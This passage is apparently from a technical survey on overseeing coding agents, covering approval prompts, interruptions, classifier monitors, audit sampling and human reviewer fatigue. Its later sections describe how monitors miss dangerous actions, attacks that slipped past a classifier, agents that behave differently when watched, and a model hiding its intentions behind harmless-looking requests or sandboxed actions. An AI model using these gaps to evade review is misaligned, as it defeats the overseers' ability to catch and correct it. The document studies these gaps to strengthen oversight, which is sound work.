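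People respond late both when a program hands them control and when they decide for themselves to take over. Kobayashi (2026) argues in *CubeDAgger* that this delay does little harm in static tasks but can be fatal in dynamic ones, where an abrupt change of command may unbalance a robot. A repository that nobody else is using is static in this sense because nothing changes while the developer reads, but a live service with customers is dynamic.

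CubeDAgger gets an action from the expert at every step and blends it with several proposals from the agent, so control never changes hands abruptly. With a human expert, a real robot learned to scoop up balls from 30 minutes of interaction. But the expert has to pay attention throughout, and two shell commands can't be sensibly blended.

A long, uninterrupted takeover avoids most of these problems. But Wang and Kantor (2026) note in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that the longer the expert stays in control, the less the states resemble the agent's own. They let the expert make a clean correction, then generate variations on it offline that imitate the agent's typical errors and lead back to the expert's path. In simulation, this worked as well as the best amount of artificial error they could find by trial, though the expert was a program, not a person.

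Each change of control also takes time in itself. In the LazyDAgger work, Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = L\,C + D_H,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ is the time each switch takes and $D_H$ is the number of actions she performs, each taking one unit of time. Ten takeovers of two actions each have a burden of $20L + 20$. Two takeovers of ten actions each have a burden of $4L + 20$. If an action takes a developer a minute and a switch takes five, that is 120 minutes against 40 for the same amount of correction.

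On three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger's longer takeovers reduced the number of switches by 60% on average compared with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger had the lower burden at any switching time on one task, but on the other two it did so only when a switch took longer than 4.3 actions on one and 7.6 on the other. A developer who has to read a long history before she can act probably takes much longer than that to switch. The burden formula assumes that the task can wait during a handover.

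### One expert for many agents

Developers often run several agents at once, so a correction may have to wait while the expert deals with another agent. In the running example, an agent that starts a new run as soon as it finishes the last makes a mistake about every 300 seconds. If each mistake takes the reviewer 60 seconds, one agent uses 20% of her time and five use all of it.

Delays become serious well before that. In a standard queueing model, where mistakes arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of 60 seconds, the average response time is 60 seconds divided by the share of her time that is free. With two agents, the average response takes 100 seconds, or 33 steps. With four, it takes 300 seconds, or 100 steps, which is twice the length of a run.

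Even this assumes that she can find the mistakes without reading everything else. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 34 to 47 tokens per second for the output of coding agents and about 5 for ordinary reading. At those rates, she can read at most about a sixth of what a single agent writes.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors among many robots, using a simulation of 100 robots and ten supervisors. Supervisors chose which robots to help according to a priority score, and each takeover lasted at least five time steps so that they didn't keep switching. The main measure was return on human effort, roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spent helping.

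The best rule for assigning supervisors prioritized stuck robots, then those in unfamiliar states, then those at risk of getting stuck. But early in training, it left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could focus on corrections that every robot could learn from. Its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of other rules.

The supervisors in those simulations were programs. In a test with four real robot arms and two human supervisors, the same rule still did best, but by a small margin. People choose freely between equally good actions, which makes a robot uncertain in states where it doesn't need help. The model behind the method also assumes that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly, so it leaves out the delays that matter most here.

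Long and colleagues found those delays when they interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research group. The developers most commonly ran three coding sessions at once. Many overlooked agents that had hit an error or stopped to ask a question. An agent waiting for an answer does no damage, but its work stops until the developer replies. One developer couldn't remember what they had asked an agent to do.

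The researchers then built a dashboard that uses a language model to flag sessions that need attention, and tested it with 16 developers on short tasks. The developers completed tickets 63% faster and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard helped them find the right session faster, but they still had to work out what was wrong there.

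### What it costs to shorten the lag

Several recent reviews, including *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the alternatives in use: approval before an action, review afterwards, and a halt when something looks risky.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a team can choose differently for each task and each tool. The table compares some options for the running example. It assumes that every human review takes 60 seconds and catches every mistake, that a rejected action wastes one step, and that a rejected block wastes all ten of its steps. The fast model takes 3 seconds per step and catches 80% of mistakes, and the reviewer catches the remaining mistakes 20 steps later.

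| Arrangement | Time for a 50-step run | Bound on extra cost | What happens to an irreversible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer steps in after 60 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 11 | It takes effect |
| Approval before every step | 52.5 minutes | 0.5 | She rejects it |
| Approval before two risky steps | 4.5 minutes | 11 | She rejects it, if the rule picks out that step |
| Review of each ten-step block before it takes effect | 7.5 minutes | 5 | She rejects the block |
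| Fast model checks every step first | 5 minutes | 2.6 | It takes effect one time in five |

Pausing for approval removes the lag, but approving every step makes the run 21 times as long. It also wears out the reviewer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse, and she would then no longer catch every mistake. Pausing only before risky steps takes far less time and effort, and still covers the actions where a late correction is useless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar approach, in which agents pause before consequential actions and flag irreversible ones.

 

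Reviewing work in larger blocks is a compromise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists reviewing plans before the agent carries them out. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) already plan with the agent and set limits in advance, as well as watching it and checking its results. Ten steps is a realistic size for a block. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

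A plan is quicker to read than the commands that carry it out, but it can't cover what the agent finds along the way. Suppose a developer approves a plan to test a change on a copy of the database. At step 7 the agent finds that the copy is missing and uses the live database instead. Her approval protects the live database only if the agent has to stop whenever it departs from the plan. Reviewing a finished block of steps before it takes effect would also catch the problem, if the agent worked in a sandbox. But one early mistake can waste the whole block, and ten steps may take much longer than a minute to review.

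A faster model can check every step, but it also makes mistakes. If it flags 2% of correct steps, it raises about one false alarm per run, and each takes a minute of the reviewer's time. A system's ability to pick out doubtful cases can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

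*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested automatic guards on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many difficult ones, and found that a guard couldn't safely decide the hard ones without a person. Human reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Turan also modelled a reviewer who tires as requests increase, and found that safety was highest when the guard sent the reviewer some of the actions but not all of them, because a tired reviewer let more bad actions through. No human data support this result yet, so a team would have to measure how its own reviewers' error rates change with the number of requests.

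## Approving, interrupting and monitoring agents in use

In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action and the agent trains on it. In everyday use, a coding agent more often requests a developer's permission to run a command, which she grants or denies. Her decision affects that run but usually isn't used to train the agent. Increasingly, a second model approves or denies commands in her place.

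### What a rejection teaches

Suppose an agent could run any of 100 commands at some step, and only one is right. A developer can teach the agent what to do there by naming the right command. If she only approves or rejects each attempt, an agent that tries the commands in random order gets 49.5 rejections on average before it finds the right one.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, proved a general version of this. They assume that some rule in the learner's class is always right. With yes-or-no feedback, the best learner then makes at most about $k$ times as many mistakes as it would if it saw the right answers, where $k$ is the number of possible actions. For some classes the ratio is that large. With two actions the learner makes no extra mistakes, because rejecting one action identifies the other as right.

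The price also depends on how many rules the learner has to choose among. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, show that the best possible regret over $N$ rounds is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\min\big\{|\mathcal H| + \sqrt{N},\ \sqrt{kN\ln|\mathcal H|}\big\},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and a million rounds, the first expression gives 2,000. That is about what a learner would manage if it saw the right answers, and it is the same for 200 commands as for two. A language model can follow vastly more rules than that, so the second expression applies, and the regret is about $\sqrt{k}$ times as high as with full answers.

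Both results assume that only one action is right, or at most a few. Coding tasks often have more right actions than that. If 20 of the 100 commands are right, the average number of rejections falls from 49.5 to 3.8.

An approval gives an agent more information than a rejection because it confirms a correct action, as a label would. But an agent that is right 99% of the time gets most of its approvals for things it already does well, and gets rejections in the states where it needs help.

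A developer can make a rejection more informative by making it broader. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a developer refuses only a command that deletes a table, the agent may try to empty the table instead. Refusing any change to the live database rules out hundreds of commands at once.

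### Oversight that leaves the agent unchanged

An answer, however informative, doesn't improve an agent unless someone retrains it. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Either choice changes only what the agent is allowed to do.

DAgger's no-regret argument depends on retraining, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to improve when the developer only approves, interrupts or monitors its actions. In the running example, the agent makes about 500 mistakes in its first 1,000 runs and about 500 in the next 1,000, however many the developer stops, so her workload doesn't fall.

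The workload can still fall for other reasons. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that its staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The model and the product were changing, and people may have learned to give better instructions, so these figures aren't evidence that the interventions improved the agent.

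Software around the model can also learn from a developer's answers. Salerno and colleagues describe *Hedwig* (2026), a system that derives guidelines from developers' decisions and uses them to adjust when the agent asks for input. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If a developer approves database commands without reading them, a system that learns from her approvals may stop asking about database commands.

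### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. If an agent is wrong on 1% of steps, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a careful reviewer of a good agent from someone who always clicks yes.

To tell them apart, someone has to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

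The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. If the developer in the running example caught ordinary mistakes at the same rate, her approvals would lower the bound on extra cost only from 1 to 0.86.

Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

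Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Code review can miss harmful actions, since a command that copies a password file may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) records actual behaviour outside Anthropic, in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the table, a turn is everything the agent does from a user's message until the agent next stops, which can include many steps.

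| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission prompts switched off | 25% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, newer users | About 20% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, after 750 sessions | Over 40% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
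| Turns that newer users interrupt | 5% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Turns that experienced users interrupt | About 9% | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Turns that open-source developers interrupt | 4.5% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Turns after which open-source developers push back | About 46% | Baumann and colleagues |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. The drawback is that reviewers often have little time to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in SWE-chat, so most turns would end before a reviewer who takes a minute to react could interrupt.

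In SWE-chat, the interruption rate stayed stable over time. We would expect this if interruptions don't improve the agent, but the users, tasks and models all changed too.

The two datasets differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their sample consists of early adopters working in public, so these rates may not hold for developers in general.

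Interruptions would also make poor training labels. Anthropic had Claude classify users' reasons for interrupting. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A team that treated every interruption as a rejection would mark many correct actions as wrong. Pushback that users type after a turn is more useful because it often includes a correction or describes what failed.

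### When a model does the approving

In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default approver for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, a single model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. If that verdict is to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.

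The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, far more than the testers did. The two also tended to miss the same commands. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

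In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. A careless approval stays in the history that the classifier reads, so it can do harm later in the run.

OpenAI's version is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

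### The monitor as a learner

A monitor model that passes or flags an agent's steps has its own covariate shift problem. The monitor can be treated as the learner and human auditors as the expert. Its input is the agent's history and proposed action, and its loss is 1 when its verdict differs from the auditors'. Because the agent produces these inputs, when a developer updates the agent, the monitor receives steps unlike those it was trained on.

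Suppose a monitor is wrong on 1% of the old agent's steps. The new agent spends 90% of its time on the same mix of steps and 10% on steps the old one never took. The monitor's error rate on the new agent could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. It might also stay at 1%, but the old test results can't show which is true.

The monitor causes some of this shift, though most of it comes from elsewhere. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent tries something else and reaches states it would not have reached without the block. Making a monitor stricter therefore changes which steps it has to judge.

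To apply DAgger here, a team would run the current agent with the current monitor, have auditors label a sample of the steps, retrain the monitor on all the labels so far, and repeat. If the updates have low regret, the monitor's average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single monitor in hindsight, even if the agent changes every round. A low average does not guarantee low error on the next agent, so the team would need to run new audits each time the agent is updated.

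As with any gate, the audits must include steps that the monitor passed. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a model review its internal agents' sessions after they end and send suspicious ones to people. Labels on those sessions alone would correct the monitor's false alarms but not its misses.

Theorists study this problem as apple tasting, in which the learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that fits a monitor well. Exactly one kind of step is harmful, out of an unlimited number of kinds, and the monitor isn't told which. If it were told after every step whether that step was harmful, it would need only one mistake to identify the harmful kind. If it gets this feedback only for the steps it flags, its worst-case number of mistakes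 grows with $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ steps, or roughly 1,000 in a million. It can find the harmful kind only by flagging steps that turn out to be harmless, and those false alarms count as mistakes. Random audits of the steps it passes supply the missing feedback without stopping the agent.

The evidence on how well monitors work under distribution shift is mixed, and much of it concerns probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations, both of which are normal for agents.

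*Legible Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results for probes that detect when a model has mixed up which facts belong to which entity in its prompt. The researchers trained each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probe still detected these mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did on all six models, and on five of the six when two changes were combined. But the models themselves did not change, whereas updating an agent changes its activations as well as the text.

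Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Removing them also avoids one source of distribution shift, since a new agent with a different writing style should look much like the old one to the classifier, as long as it runs similar commands.

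Updating the monitor can also introduce new errors. After Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. On a separate set of attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. An audit after an update therefore needs to include old cases as well as new ones.

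### Auditing the steps that a monitor passes

Suppose auditors pick 300 steps at random from those the monitor passed and find no errors. If the true error rate among passed steps were 1%, the probability of finding none would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for this calculation, in which the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about $3/n$ when there are no events in $n$ cases.

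In the running example, the agent makes mistakes on 1% of its steps without a monitor, so an audit that puts the limit at 1% can't show that the monitor is reducing mistakes. To show that the rate among passed steps is below 0.2%, the team would need to audit about 1,500 steps and find no errors. One error among the original 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The result also depends on how the auditors choose the steps and how carefully they read them:

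- **The steps should come from different runs.** Six complete runs of 50 steps also contain 300 steps, but errors tend to cluster. If all six are clean, the share of runs with an error could still be as high as 39%.
- **Risky steps need their own sample.** In OpenAI's illustration, 300 steps drawn from everything that went ahead would include only about 21 that the reviewing model had approved. The rest would be sandboxed steps that it never saw.
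- **Auditors miss errors too.** If they notice 80% of the errors they read, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. If they were no better than the testers at the permission prompts, it would be about 7%.

At five minutes per step, an audit of 300 steps takes 25 hours. It covers one version of the agent, working with one version of the monitor on one mix of tasks. If the team updates the agent or starts using it on database migrations instead of bug fixes, the 1% limit no longer applies.

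### Agents that behave differently when observed

These calculations assume that the agent acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If it can tell when someone is watching, then being watched is part of its state, and every label comes from a watched state. The agent could make no mistakes in those states and still make many when unwatched. More audits or rounds of training wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would add data only from watched states.

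It helps to choose the steps for people to read at random from logs of ordinary use, after the run, so that the agent can't predict which ones they will read. But this works only if the log shows what the agent was doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions may make a request that looks harmless to Auto-review, or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.
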